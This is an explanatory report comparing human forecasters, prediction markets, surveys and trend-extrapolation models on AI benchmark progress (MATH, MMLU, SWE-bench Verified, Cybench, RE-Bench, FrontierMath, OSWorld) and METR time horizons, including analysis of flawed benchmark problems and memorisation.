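| Forecast | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 50.3% | 67.5% |
| Straight trend for twelve months | 85.1% | 81.9% |
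| Hypermind median | 64.1% | 72.5% |
| Metaculus median | 74% | about 82% |
| Steinhardt's median | 73% | 82% |
| Result | 69.6% | 86.4% |

The actual scores fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. On MATH, slowing the trend reduced the error from 15.5 points to 1.4, and his later adjustments raised it to 3.4. On MMLU, his elaborate forecast was almost identical to a straight line rising 1.2 points a month, the rate he had chosen from past results. Choosing that rate also took judgement, because the MMLU record had risen by between 0.8 and 2.5 points a month, depending on which earlier models he started from, and those rates lead to forecasts from 77% to 97%.

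The resolution rule also affected how accurate his MATH forecast looked. The work behind the 69.6% also produced a score about ten points higher by using a better way of choosing among answers, but that score didn't count because it relied on training data that the rules excluded. If it had counted, his forecast would have been several points too low instead of 3.4 points too high. Shortly after the deadline, GPT-4 reached 84.3% by writing and running code, and readers of his review disagreed about whether scores achieved this way should count in later years.

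### Ranking the forecasters

Steinhardt ranked Metaculus first and himself a very close second. He put the AI experts from a separate 2022 tournament third, that tournament's superforecasters fourth, and the Hypermind forecasters last. Hypermind was fairly accurate on MATH, but the MMLU result was again far outside its forecast distribution, even though its forecasters had a month longer than Steinhardt to gather information.

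The middle of this ranking is provisional. The tournament's questions were about 2024, not 2023, so he compared its forecasts with the Metaculus crowd's forecasts for 2024, made a year later, which favours whoever agrees with Metaculus. He was also ranking himself and decided doubtful cases on the MATH question, although the main results were published numbers that needed little interpretation. The order of the top two means very little because the ranking covers only two benchmarks.

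The experts' better results reversed his impression from the first year, when he had thought researchers were even more pessimistic than forecasters. He suggested that researchers who agree to register forecasts may be better informed than most, and that people think harder about a formal forecast than about a casual remark.

A participant in both Hypermind and the tournament replied that Hypermind's traders seemed less informed, and that its display of current scores probably lowered their estimates. The participant had skipped the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result months before the public did.

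### Metaculus's wider record

Metaculus did well on these two questions but less well on a larger sample. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, commissioned 111 questions about AI progress on the site. By June 2023, 69 had resolved clearly. They covered benchmark scores, computing hardware, numbers of research papers, and economic measures such as the market value of technology companies.

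The foundation analyzed where each result fell in the crowd's forecast distribution. If the crowd had no bias, results would be spread evenly across its percentiles. The results were spread evenly over all 69 questions combined, but opposite errors offset each other. The crowd expected too little progress on benchmarks and too much growth in computing hardware and papers. It also slightly overestimated the economic measures, though this could be chance.

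The crowd beat a flat distribution, which treats every allowed value as equally likely, on about 70% of the questions. Its average logarithmic score (higher is better, and a flat distribution gets zero) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all numerical questions on Metaculus, though these questions may have been harder. Accuracy didn't depend noticeably on how far ahead people were forecasting or how many took part.

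Many of the compute questions concerned the world's fastest supercomputers, which mostly run scientific simulations. The forecasters' errors on the compute questions are therefore weak evidence that they overestimated the compute available for training AI or underestimated how much AI would improve with it. The benchmark finding is more relevant here, though it comes from only some of the 69 questions.

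In July 2021, an earlier analysis of 64 Metaculus questions on AI found weak evidence of the opposite bias, towards expecting too much progress. A commenter on *Personal forecasting retrospective 2020 2022* cites that analysis as a reason not to infer too much from MATH and MMLU, but grants that they are more relevant than the average AI question. The two analyses don't necessarily conflict, because Open Philanthropy's sample showed no bias until its author separated benchmarks from everything else.

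## Forecasters against simple extrapolation in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The AI experts and superforecasters whom Steinhardt ranked third and fourth took part in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute ran the tournament to find out whether people who disagree about threats to humanity could change each other's minds. Some questions were about AI benchmarks, and the institute later compared the participants' accuracy with that of two simple algorithms, one of which extended past trends.

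### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. Williams, in a post written with the institute, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. The institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reverses the two numbers, and a later post repeats its sentence almost word for word, so the reversal looks like a copied mistake. Williams's count is probably right, since Williams's post credits a fact-checker. The accuracy results don't depend on which count is correct.

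The experts specialised in AI, climate change, nuclear war, pandemics and related risks. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they and the superforecasters first forecast alone, then debated in online groups made up only of experts or only of superforecasters. Later the organisers merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, and the members debated again and resubmitted their individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. They could earn rewards for accuracy and for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

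Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025) that experts and superforecasters did little to change each other's minds about the largest risks in four months of discussion. On a more technical question, the cost of the largest AI training run, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after the discussion.

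Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. By mid-2025 the institute could score 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Those 38 questions covered biological and nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture, AI benchmarks and other measures of AI progress. (*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* gives the tournament's total as 59 questions rather than 172, apparently because it counts a question about several dates only once.)

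### What the participants expected of AI

The institute's summary of the results, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, gives the probability each group had assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. One question concerned QuALITY, a multiple-choice test on long passages of text. The last concerned a gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which AI systems achieved in July 2025.

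| Question | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The first three rows presumably give the chance of a score at least as high as the one that models reached, since any exact score has a probability near zero. If so, the MATH result was at about the 91st percentile of the superforecasters' distribution and the 79th percentile of the experts'.

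The percentages in those rows are the probabilities that forecasters gave to a score at least as high as the actual result. A figure of 50% means that the result equaled the forecaster's median, so a higher number is better only up to 50%. Someone who predicted a perfect score on every benchmark would have a figure of 100% and would still have been wrong. The experts' 43.5% on QuALITY was therefore close to ideal, and their median there was only a little too low.

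The Olympiad item was a yes-or-no question that resolved yes, so a higher probability was a better forecast. The experts' Brier score was 0.84 and the superforecasters' was 0.95, both far worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would have scored.

There were only four results, but they were all on the same side. A calibrated group's figures in the table should average about 50% over many questions. With four independent questions, a calibrated group would average 9.7% or less, as the superforecasters did, about once in a thousand tries, and 24.6% or less, as the experts did, about once in 25. But the questions weren't independent. If all four had moved together completely, the chances would be roughly one in ten for the superforecasters and one in four for the experts. The true chances are between these extremes, so the evidence that the superforecasters were biased towards slow progress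 is fairly good, and the evidence that the experts were is much weaker.

The experts were closer than the other forecasters on all four of these questions, although *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) claims that experts underpredicted benchmark progress even more than other forecasters did. Steinhardt's ranking also placed the experts ahead, but it used forecasts from this same tournament, so it isn't independent confirmation.

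The experts' lead may owe something to a general habit of expecting faster change. They also expected more progress in climate technology, where there was less than either group had predicted:

| Quantity in 2024 | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity, per kg | $3.50 | $4.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

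Different specialists answered the AI and climate questions, so a single group of optimists can't explain both patterns. Still, experts in a technology may tend to expect it to advance quickly, which would make AI experts look insightful and carbon capture experts look too optimistic. Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate.

### People against two algorithms

The first algorithm predicted no change from current values, and the second extended the current trend. The institute's summary gives no further detail about them. Building a trend algorithm requires choosing how many past values to use, whether to extend them by a fixed amount or a fixed percentage each year, and what to do when the trend passes a limit such as 100%. For a yes-or-no question about a rare disaster, both algorithms would normally predict that it won't happen.

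According to the institute, individual participants failed to beat either algorithm. Taking the median of their forecasts improved accuracy by roughly one standard deviation of the variation between participants. If accuracy followed a bell curve, that would move a typical participant from the middle of the field to ahead of about five people in six. There was weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change algorithm and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation.

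That improvement was much larger than the difference between kinds of forecaster. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. A separate sample of college graduates, mostly from Britain and the United States, answered some of the same questions and scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, or around the 3rd percentile on a bell curve. The participants' skill and effort evidently improved their accuracy, but a simple rule still matched them.

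For anyone deciding whom to trust, the medians matter more than the individual results, because a person who can consult one forecaster can usually consult several. A lack of evidence that the medians beat the trend algorithm isn't evidence that they lost to it. With 38 independent questions, the average difference in accuracy between the median and the algorithm would have to be about a third of the standard deviation of that difference across questions to stand out clearly from chance. Several of the questions were related, so the real threshold was probably higher, and the median could have had a modest advantage that the test was too small to detect.

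The participants' forecasts were fixed by the end of October 2022, but the institute may have chosen the algorithms' rules later. If it did, the algorithms' results are a backtest. Such simple rules leave less room to adjust a method until it fits, but the choices about past values and limits can still matter a great deal.

### Which questions favoured the algorithms

The institute says the algorithms did well because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen, and many others were about quantities that change slowly.

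The first kind of question can favor an algorithm over a more accurate forecaster. Suppose a disaster has a 2% chance of happening before the deadline, and the forecaster correctly puts it at 2% while the algorithm puts it at 0%. If the disaster doesn't happen, the forecaster's Brier score is 0.0004 and the algorithm's is a perfect 0. Over a very large number of such questions, the forecaster would have the better average, 0.0196 against 0.02, because the algorithm scores 1 each time a disaster happens. But with only ten independent questions, there is an 82% chance that no disaster happens and the algorithm wins all ten.

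Carbon capture is an example of a slow-moving quantity. Assuming that the amount captured didn't fall between 2022 and 2024, the 2022 value was between zero and 0.01 million tonnes. A no-change forecast therefore missed by at most 0.01 million tonnes, while the superforecasters' median missed by 0.31 million and the experts' by 0.59 million.

Neither reason applies to the AI benchmarks, where scores were rising quickly. Yet those questions were such a small part of the total that the algorithms could have done badly on them and still come out ahead. If, hypothetically, the trend algorithm beat people by 0.2 standard deviations on 34 questions and lost to them by a full standard deviation on the four AI questions in the table, it would still be ahead by an average of 0.07 standard deviations across all 38. It could also have beaten people easily on AI and lost some of that lead elsewhere.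 The institute's summary doesn't give the algorithms' results on the AI questions separately, so we can't tell from the pooled comparison which of these happened.

### Reconstructing the benchmark forecasts

Earlier records allow a rough reconstruction for two of the benchmarks. At the end of June 2022 the best MMLU score was 67.5%. A year later it was 86.4%, and since a record can't fall, the best score in 2024 must have been at least that. A no-change forecast made in June 2022 therefore missed by 19 points or more. (One made just before the tournament closed could have used any newer record and missed by less.)

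Extending the trend at any of the past rates Steinhardt could have chosen would have been more accurate than the no-change forecast. The slowest rate, 0.8 points a month, leads to 91.5% at the end of 2024, and the faster ones reach the 100% limit. The true record was between 86.4% and 100%, so the slowest rate missed by at most 8.5 points and the faster ones by at most 13.6.

MATH is harder for the trend algorithm because Minerva's jump to 50.3% came during the tournament. The record was flat until then, so an algorithm using data up to 29 June 2022, the day before the jump, would have forecast 6.9% for 2024. That matches the no-change forecast and is at least 62 points too low.

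The trend forecasts 6.9% for the end of 2024 if the data end on 29 June, but 100% if they include the jump on 30 June. Steinhardt's estimate of the rate, which included the jump, was 2.9 points a month, enough for the record to reach 100% before the end of 2023. The 100% forecast was more accurate than a forecast of no change from 50.3% if the record ended up above about 75%. That seems likely, since GPT-4 had reached 84.3% by running code in 2023, though the question's rules may have excluded such scores.

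The capped trends were probably too high, whereas the tournament participants' forecasts were too low. Comparing the sizes of the two errors would require the participants' median forecasts for MATH and MMLU. These can't be calculated from the probabilities in the first table, because a forecaster with a median of 70% and a wide range can give a high score the same chance as a forecaster with a median of 80% and a narrow range.

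For the Olympiad, there was hardly any trend to extend, because no AI system had come close to a gold medal by 2022, and years without one don't indicate when the first will come. A forecaster could have used scores on easier mathematics tests such as MATH instead, but would have needed a way to translate them into Olympiad results. In their simplest form, both algorithms would have produced a forecast of no gold medal by 2025, which is worse than the experts' 8.6% probability of one.

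### Would a compute-based forecast have helped?

The institute's algorithm extrapolated trends over time, so its success against the participants is weak evidence about forecasts based on scaling relations. Those forecasts also need a projection of compute, and the tournament provides some evidence of how people would have projected compute in 2022.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, another post by the institute, compares the participants' forecasts of AI spending with the numbers in a model by Epoch AI. The superforecasters' answers implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by about 6 to 11% a year, and the experts' implied 6 to 20%. Epoch AI used 34 to 91%. Few AI specialists contributed to the expert figure. The questions also extended to 2050, so participants may have expected faster growth in the first few years.

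Some participants who expected low spending argued that training costs had been steady at around $10 million for several years. Others argued that the current growth in costs couldn't continue for many more years. These arguments are hard to reconcile, because the second assumes that costs were growing.

The growth in compute since 2020 makes the participants' figures look much too low for the near term, though Epoch AI's range was an estimate and doesn't prove them wrong. If compute grows 5x a year while spending grows by no more than 20%, each dollar has to buy more than four times as much computation as it did the year before.

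Even an accurate scaling curve could have produced benchmark forecasts that were too low if participants had combined it with their low forecasts of spending. In the invented example from the second section, a tenfold increase in compute raises a score from 30% to 50%. Starting from 50%, and holding algorithms and the price of computation fixed, the spending growth that superforecasters expected would raise the score to between 51% and 52% in two years. The experts' figures would raise it to between 51% and 53%, and Epoch AI's to between 55% and 62%. Cheaper computation and better algorithms would raise all of these scores, but the gap between them would remain.

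## A statistical model against a survey on three benchmarks for the end of 2025

In early 2025, a statistical model and a survey of several hundred people forecast the same three benchmarks for the end of that year. This allows a more direct comparison than the tournament, which couldn't show whether a trend line beats people on benchmark scores. AI Digest, a website of AI explainers, closed its survey on 20 January. Pimpale and colleagues published the model in February, and AI Digest published a summary of the survey answers in May, so neither forecast is likely to have influenced the other.

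All three benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line. SWE-bench Verified has 500 real software problems, and Cybench has 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. RE-Bench has seven open-ended machine-learning tasks, such as making a program run faster on a graphics chip. On each RE-Bench task, the starting code scores 0 and an expert's reference solution scores 1, so a score above 1 means a better solution than the expert's.

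### From release date to rating to score

The statistical model first predicts how highly people will rate the best AI model on a given date, then converts that rating into a benchmark score. The ratings come from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two AI models' answers and pick the one they prefer. The Elo system, also used in chess, turns these choices into a rating for each AI model. A lead of 100 points means people are expected to prefer the higher-rated model's answer about 64% of the time.

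Pimpale and colleagues fitted two formulas:

rating = c × release date + d

score = σ(e × rating + f)

They fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had outperformed. They fitted the S-curve to all models, because they expected the relation between rating and score to be the same for strong and weak models.

The published data are enough to roughly reconstruct one of the forecasts. Seven of the models had the highest rating to date when they were released, from GPT-3.5 Turbo at 1106 (dated March 2022 in the data) to OpenAI's o1 at 1335 in December 2024. A line fitted to these seven ratings rises about 77 points a year and reaches about 1400 in January 2026. With the simple tools that Pimpale and colleagues gave every model, o1 solved 34% of SWE-bench Verified. An S-curve fitted to all the models' scores gives about 55% at a rating of 1400, close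 to the published forecast of 54%.

That is the low-elicitation forecast, for a model with simple tools. The high-elicitation forecast also uses the best scores from public leaderboards, where developers had tuned their tools and prompts to the benchmark. It gives 87% for SWE-bench Verified, and it is the one to compare with the state of the art. (One summary in the paper gives 85% instead.)

Ratings have practical advantages over compute and benchmark averages because they are public for almost every frontier model and have no maximum. But a rating only has meaning relative to the other models on the site, so 1400 in early 2025 and 1400 a year later may reflect different abilities. People's preferences in conversation are also an imperfect guide to skill at fixing software. GPT-4o and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet were rated 1285 and 1284, but GPT-4o solved 21% of SWE-bench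 Verified and Claude solved 33%.

### The backtest

Before forecasting, Pimpale and colleagues backtested six methods on 38 models and six benchmarks. Two methods predicted scores directly from compute or release date. The other four first predicted either the Chatbot Arena rating or the first principal component, the general measure of ability that Ruan and colleagues derived from several benchmarks. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models in percentage points.

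| Intermediate step | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Chatbot Arena rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best methods start from the release date. But when Pimpale and colleagues predicted the scores of all models instead of only the frontier ones, compute did better, with a typical error of 10.2 points against 14.6 for release date. This makes sense because developers release small, weak models all the time, and their release dates don't separate them from large ones. The problem mostly disappears when the forecast covers only the best model.

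For the real forecasts, they used the second-best method, which predicts a rating from the date and then a score from the rating, because many frontier models lacked the benchmark results needed to calculate the first principal component.

The backtest only weakly supports a forecast of agents' scores a year ahead. Pimpale and colleagues point out that some of its test periods lasted only two months. The six benchmarks consist of questions and instructions, not long tasks with tools. All the models were open-weight, so the "frontier" in the backtest was behind the real one. Some of the scores also look wrong. The leaderboard gave Qwen2.5-72B 1% on the hardest MATH problems but gave its predecessor, Qwen2-72B, 38%. It is more likely that the scoring failed to recognise correctly formatted answers than that the newer model was so much worse at maths.

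### The survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey opened on 30 November 2024 and showed respondents the best AI score at the time and information on human performance for each benchmark. All questions were optional, and between 345 and 380 of the 421 respondents answered each benchmark question.

The survey's respondents were the self-selected group from the first section. Most had little experience in AI and expected fast progress, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every task better than humans would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. Some had strong credentials, including Ajeya Cotra, who researches AI forecasting and finished third, and Peter Wildeford, a regular top forecaster who finished 14th.

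### Forecasts and results

In early 2026, Epoch AI analysed the survey's accuracy. The model's forecasts are for January 2026 and the survey's are for 31 December 2025, which is close enough to compare both with the same results. Errors are forecast minus result, in percentage points for the first two benchmarks.

| Benchmark | No change | Model | Survey median | Result | No-change error | Model's error | Survey's error |
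|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 62.2% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% | −18.7 | +6.1 | +7.1 |
| Cybench | 45% | 66% | 62% | 82% | −37 | −16 | −20 |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 | −0.52 | −0.40 | −0.03 |

The no-change forecasts depend on which starting scores are used. The survey originally listed a record of 55% on SWE-bench Verified, but that rose to 62% in December. OpenAI also reported 71.7% for its unreleased o3 model that month, which Binksmith and colleagues did not count because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. On Cybench, the survey listed 35%, and the survey's organisers learned only later that a US government institute had measured 45% for o1. With the survey's original figures, the no-change errors would be 25.9 points on SWE-bench Verified and 47 points on Cybench.

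The model and the survey were both more accurate than a forecast of no change on every benchmark. The model was closer than the survey on SWE-bench Verified by one point, or five problems out of 500, and on Cybench by four points, or fewer than two of its 40 tasks. The survey was much closer on RE-Bench. With three benchmarks and no ties, one of them had to be closer on at least two, so the model's 2–1 lead is very weak evidence that its forecasts are better.

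The skill score from the first section allows comparison across the three benchmarks by measuring how much smaller a forecast's error was than that of a no-change forecast. The model's error was 67% smaller on SWE-bench Verified, 57% on Cybench and 23% on RE-Bench, an average of 49%. The survey's was 62%, 46% and 94% smaller, an average of 67%. Without RE-Bench, the averages are 62% for the model and 54% for the survey, so which did better depends on whether the RE-Bench comparison is fair.

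The model's typical error on SWE-bench Verified and Cybench was about 12 points, somewhat worse than the 9.5 points calculated the same way in its backtest. Two results are weak evidence, but one would expect a larger error from a longer forecast on a different kind of benchmark.

Metaculus' *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* put the same questions to its users, and the three or four who answered did about as well as either the model or the other survey. They forecast 77.3% on SWE-bench Verified, 62.3% on Cybench and 1.01 on RE-Bench. It isn't clear when they last updated those numbers, so they may have drawn on later news.

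### Elicitation and missing tasks on RE-Bench

The statistical model's figure of 0.73 for RE-Bench is a low-elicitation forecast. Pimpale and colleagues used METR's scores for eight AI models, and METR had made little effort to get the best performance out of those models. They found no public high-elicitation scores to add. The survey asked about the best result from any system that cost less to run than human experts. Its starting score of 0.61 came from giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 128 half-hour attempts at each task and keeping the best one. The same Claude model scored 0.51 in the data used for the statistical model.

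A crude correction raises the model's forecast to 0.83 if better elicitation adds a constant 0.10 to the score, or to 0.87 if it multiplies the score by 0.61/0.51. Both are still far below 1.13, so the difference in elicitation at the start explains between a quarter and slightly more than a third of the model's error. It could explain more if the benefit of elicitation grew during the year, as the benefit of chain-of-thought prompting grew with model size.

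The 1.13 is Gemini 3 Pro's average on only five of the seven tasks, and Epoch AI thinks Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 might have done better if tested. The model's forecast would still have been too low even if Gemini had made no progress on the other two tasks. With a score of 0 on both, its average over all seven would have been 0.81, which is above 0.73.

The missing tasks matter more for the survey. If the scores on them had been zero, the survey's median of 1.1 would have been 0.29 too high. The estimated maximum scores on individual tasks go up to about 2.5, and two scores that high would have raised the average to 1.53, leaving the median 0.43 too low. The median would have been exactly right if the missing tasks had averaged about 1.03. The survey's forecast was probably good, but an error of 0.03 makes it look more precise than the evidence allows.

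Pimpale and colleagues recognised that they knew little about RE-Bench. They expected a score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033, which is too wide to be of much use for planning. If the five-task average is representative, AI systems reached that score at least a year before the central forecast but within the interval.

### What each side knew

AI Futures Project, which ran the survey with AI Digest, reports that 138 of the 413 people on the survey's leaderboard made their forecasts before OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, and 275 made theirs afterwards. The newest AI model in Pimpale and colleagues' data was o1, so two thirds of the respondents could take into account a large advance that was missing from the statistical model's data. Their forecasts were generally higher than the earlier ones.

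Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their forecasts might be too low because the model left out run-time computation. The forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench but too high on SWE-bench Verified, although the warning applied equally to that benchmark.

On Cybench, one line of the survey's background material gave respondents an outdated starting score of 35% instead of 45%. Their median forecast of 62% was a rise of 1.11 in log-odds from 35%. The same rise from 45% gives 71%, which would have cut the survey's error from 20 points to 11 and made it more accurate than the model. Respondents might not have raised their forecasts by the full amount, but the outdated score could easily have determined which forecast was more accurate on this benchmark.

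### Did faulty questions limit SWE-bench scores?

Both forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high, perhaps because some of its problems were impossible to solve as written. For each problem, the AI system gets a real bug report and the code, and must write a fix that passes hidden tests. A correct fix can fail if those tests check for something that isn't in the report.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of them:

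| Fault | Share of the 138 problems |
|---|---|
| Tests that insist on one way of writing the solution | 35.5% |
| Tests that check for features missing from the description | 18.8% |
| Other faults | 5.1% |

In one problem, the tests import a function called get_annotation, a name that does not appear in the description, so a working solution that uses a different name fails. In another problem, the original programmer fixed three bugs at once. The description covers only one, but the tests check all three.

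The 59.4% applies only to the hard problems, so it amounts to 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, or 16.4%. If nobody could solve any of those 82 and all the others were sound, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, below both the model's 87% and the survey's 88%. A curve fitted with that ceiling, instead of the 100% that Pimpale and colleagues assumed, would have predicted a score at most 2.7 points too high.

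Epoch AI had reached a lower estimate in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* (Brand and Denain, 2025). Brand and Denain found 85 problems that none of the five best systems on the public leaderboard had solved. They checked 40 by hand and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gave an error rate of 6% for the benchmark, and extending it to problems that only one or two systems had solved gave 10%. They concluded that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, which implies a ceiling of 90% to 95%.

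The two reviews started from different sets of problems. OpenAI also counted problems as faulty if they were extremely difficult to pass, although some systems do pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had called almost impossible. If these were among the 82, at most 51 problems were out of reach, and the practical ceiling was about 90%. Epoch AI's runs fit this, since at least one model had solved 87% of the problems by early 2026. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page now labels the benchmark "Flawed" but still gives the estimate of 5% to 10%.

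OpenAI thinks memorization explains at least some of these unlikely successes. The benchmark's code and bug fixes are public, and nearly half its problems come from one well-known project, Django. While working on one Django problem, GPT-5.2 recalled a parameter from the project's release notes that the hidden tests required but the problem description did not clearly ask for. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of certain problems or their official fixes. Without memorization, the record at the end of 2025 might have been lower than 80.9%, which would have made both forecasts less accurate.

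A later score makes a hard ceiling near 81% unlikely. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in spring 2026, scored 93.9%, or about 470 of the 500 problems. Even if all its failures were on OpenAI's 82 faulty problems, it still passed about 52 of them. *Section 6*, an outside summary of the capabilities chapter in Anthropic's report on the model, says that its lead on SWE-bench remained after Anthropic filtered out solutions that looked memorised. Such a filter might miss a model that remembers only a function's name, which is sometimes enough to pass.

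Faulty questions probably slowed progress near the top of the scale and may explain part of the 6-point and 7-point errors. Chance in the timing of releases could explain the rest. The record was still about 81% in February 2026. Pimpale and colleagues had forecast that it would reach 90% around March 2026, with a 95% interval from October 2025 to September 2027. The record passed 90% that spring, so their forecast was nearly right about the date, although it was six points too high in December.

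### People who extrapolated

The survey can't separate human judgement from extrapolation, because many respondents extrapolated. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents gave for their forecasts. On RE-Bench, those who forecast between 0.9 and 1.2 tended to rely on past rates of improvement, though they drew different conclusions from them. Those who forecast more than 1.2 often argued that tasks like RE-Bench's give quick feedback and suit reasoning models. Some forecasts were above 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores on the seven tasks, probably because the respondents hadn't considered the maximum.

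On SWE-bench Verified, some respondents started from o3's 71.7% and noted that scores often rise quickly on the steep part of an S-curve. This is close to the reasoning behind the statistical model, and it produced almost the same forecast. Others pointed out that laboratories were competing to do well on this benchmark. A few started from the outdated 55%, but not enough to bring the median forecast down to the actual score.

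Epoch AI attributes the low Cybench median partly to respondents who did not extrapolate and instead wrote in general terms that the tasks were hard. Other respondents expected laboratories to avoid publishing high hacking scores because they might attract scrutiny. This was reasonable to consider when forecasting published scores, and the statistical model did not account for it, but it made the forecasts worse. More extrapolation might not have corrected the median, since the model extrapolated and was still 16 points too low.

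### FrontierMath and OSWorld

The survey also covered two benchmarks that the model did not. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, the median forecast was 40% and the result was 40.7%. On OSWorld, which tests everyday computer tasks such as adding page numbers to a document, the median forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%, up from 24.5% when the survey opened.

The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. Epoch AI puts the median about 30% below the result among people who answered before o3 and about 10% above it among those who answered afterwards. These seem to be percentage points, because o3's score of 24% was already above the earlier group's median. If so, the median was around 11% for the earlier group and 51% for the later one. The combined forecast of 40% mixes the two groups, and would have been lower if more people had answered in November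 or fewer in January.

The later group may have given too much weight to a single jump. Anson Ho, who wrote Epoch AI's analysis, says he made the same mistake. In May 2025 he expected the score to be clearly above 50% by the end of the year, and he had thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast because about three quarters of the problems were at undergraduate or graduate level. He now thinks a problem's level is a poor guide to whether AI systems can solve it, partly because a system can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument.

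OSWorld's maintainers revised most of its tasks in July 2025, while the forecasts were open, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages. The result therefore comes from a different test than the one respondents had read about. Some of the more cautious respondents thought the tasks required skill with images, which language models often lack. According to Epoch AI, systems can do much of OSWorld without using the graphical interface, which few people seem to have known at the time.

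The survey's median forecast was too low on two of the five benchmarks (Cybench and OSWorld), too high on SWE-bench Verified, and close on the other two. Forecasters in 2021 and 2022 had mostly predicted too little progress. The difference may be due more to who answered than to any general improvement in forecasting, since the survey attracted people who expected rapid progress.

### Forecasters who were too fast

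*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by AI Futures Project, a forecasting nonprofit, describes how AI might develop from 2025 to 2027. It predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025. The actual score was 74.5%, from Claude Opus 4.1. The prediction was 10.5 points too high after only a few months, whereas a no-change forecast of 72% would have been 2.5 points too low.

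In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), AI Futures Project compares the pace of progress with the pace its own scenario predicted. The score on SWE-bench Verified rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13, or about a fifth as fast. Across all the quantitative predictions, which also cover computing hardware, company revenue and other measures, the group estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

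That overall figure depends on how they combined the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, where growth was mostly on schedule, so they averaged within each category first to stop compute from dominating. A simple average of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%. The scenario was too fast by any of these measures, but they chose the method after they knew the results, and even a reasonable choice could affect how much too fast it appeared.

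The grading also fits Ho's observation, from the second section, that capabilities had recently improved without much growth in training compute. The authors are very unsure, but their best guess is that no leading company had done a substantially larger training run than the one for GPT-4.5, which came out in February 2025.

A scenario shows one possible course of events and needn't match its authors' median forecasts, so the survey answers from AI Futures Project staff are a useful check. Jonas Vollmer finished 10th of 413, Thomas Larsen 16th and Daniel Kokotajlo 41st. They did particularly well on Cybench, but each did worst on a benchmark where he had expected too much progress, which was SWE-bench Verified for Vollmer and RE-Bench for Larsen and Kokotajlo.

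Among all respondents, those who expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030 tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. Their forecasts on the five benchmarks were slightly less accurate, but a gap that size would often arise by chance (p = 0.39).

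## Trend lines against an expert panel on task length in 2026

METR's time horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI model can complete, based on how long they take a skilled person. Unlike most benchmark scores, it has no upper limit. It has grown roughly exponentially since 2019, so a forecaster can extend the trend using one number, its doubling time. In spring 2026 a panel of experts and superforecasters predicted the time horizon for the end of the year, so their forecasts can be compared directly with the trend lines.

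### From human times to a horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a test with over a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, some of them from RE-Bench. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt most of the tasks, and defines a task's length as the geometric mean of the successful completion times. If one person finishes in an hour and another in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable completion times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

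Each AI model then tries every task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write it is

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the human time for the task and β determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%, so h is the 50% horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%, which works out as h × 2^(−1.39/β). With a β of 0.6, a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours has an 80% horizon of about two.

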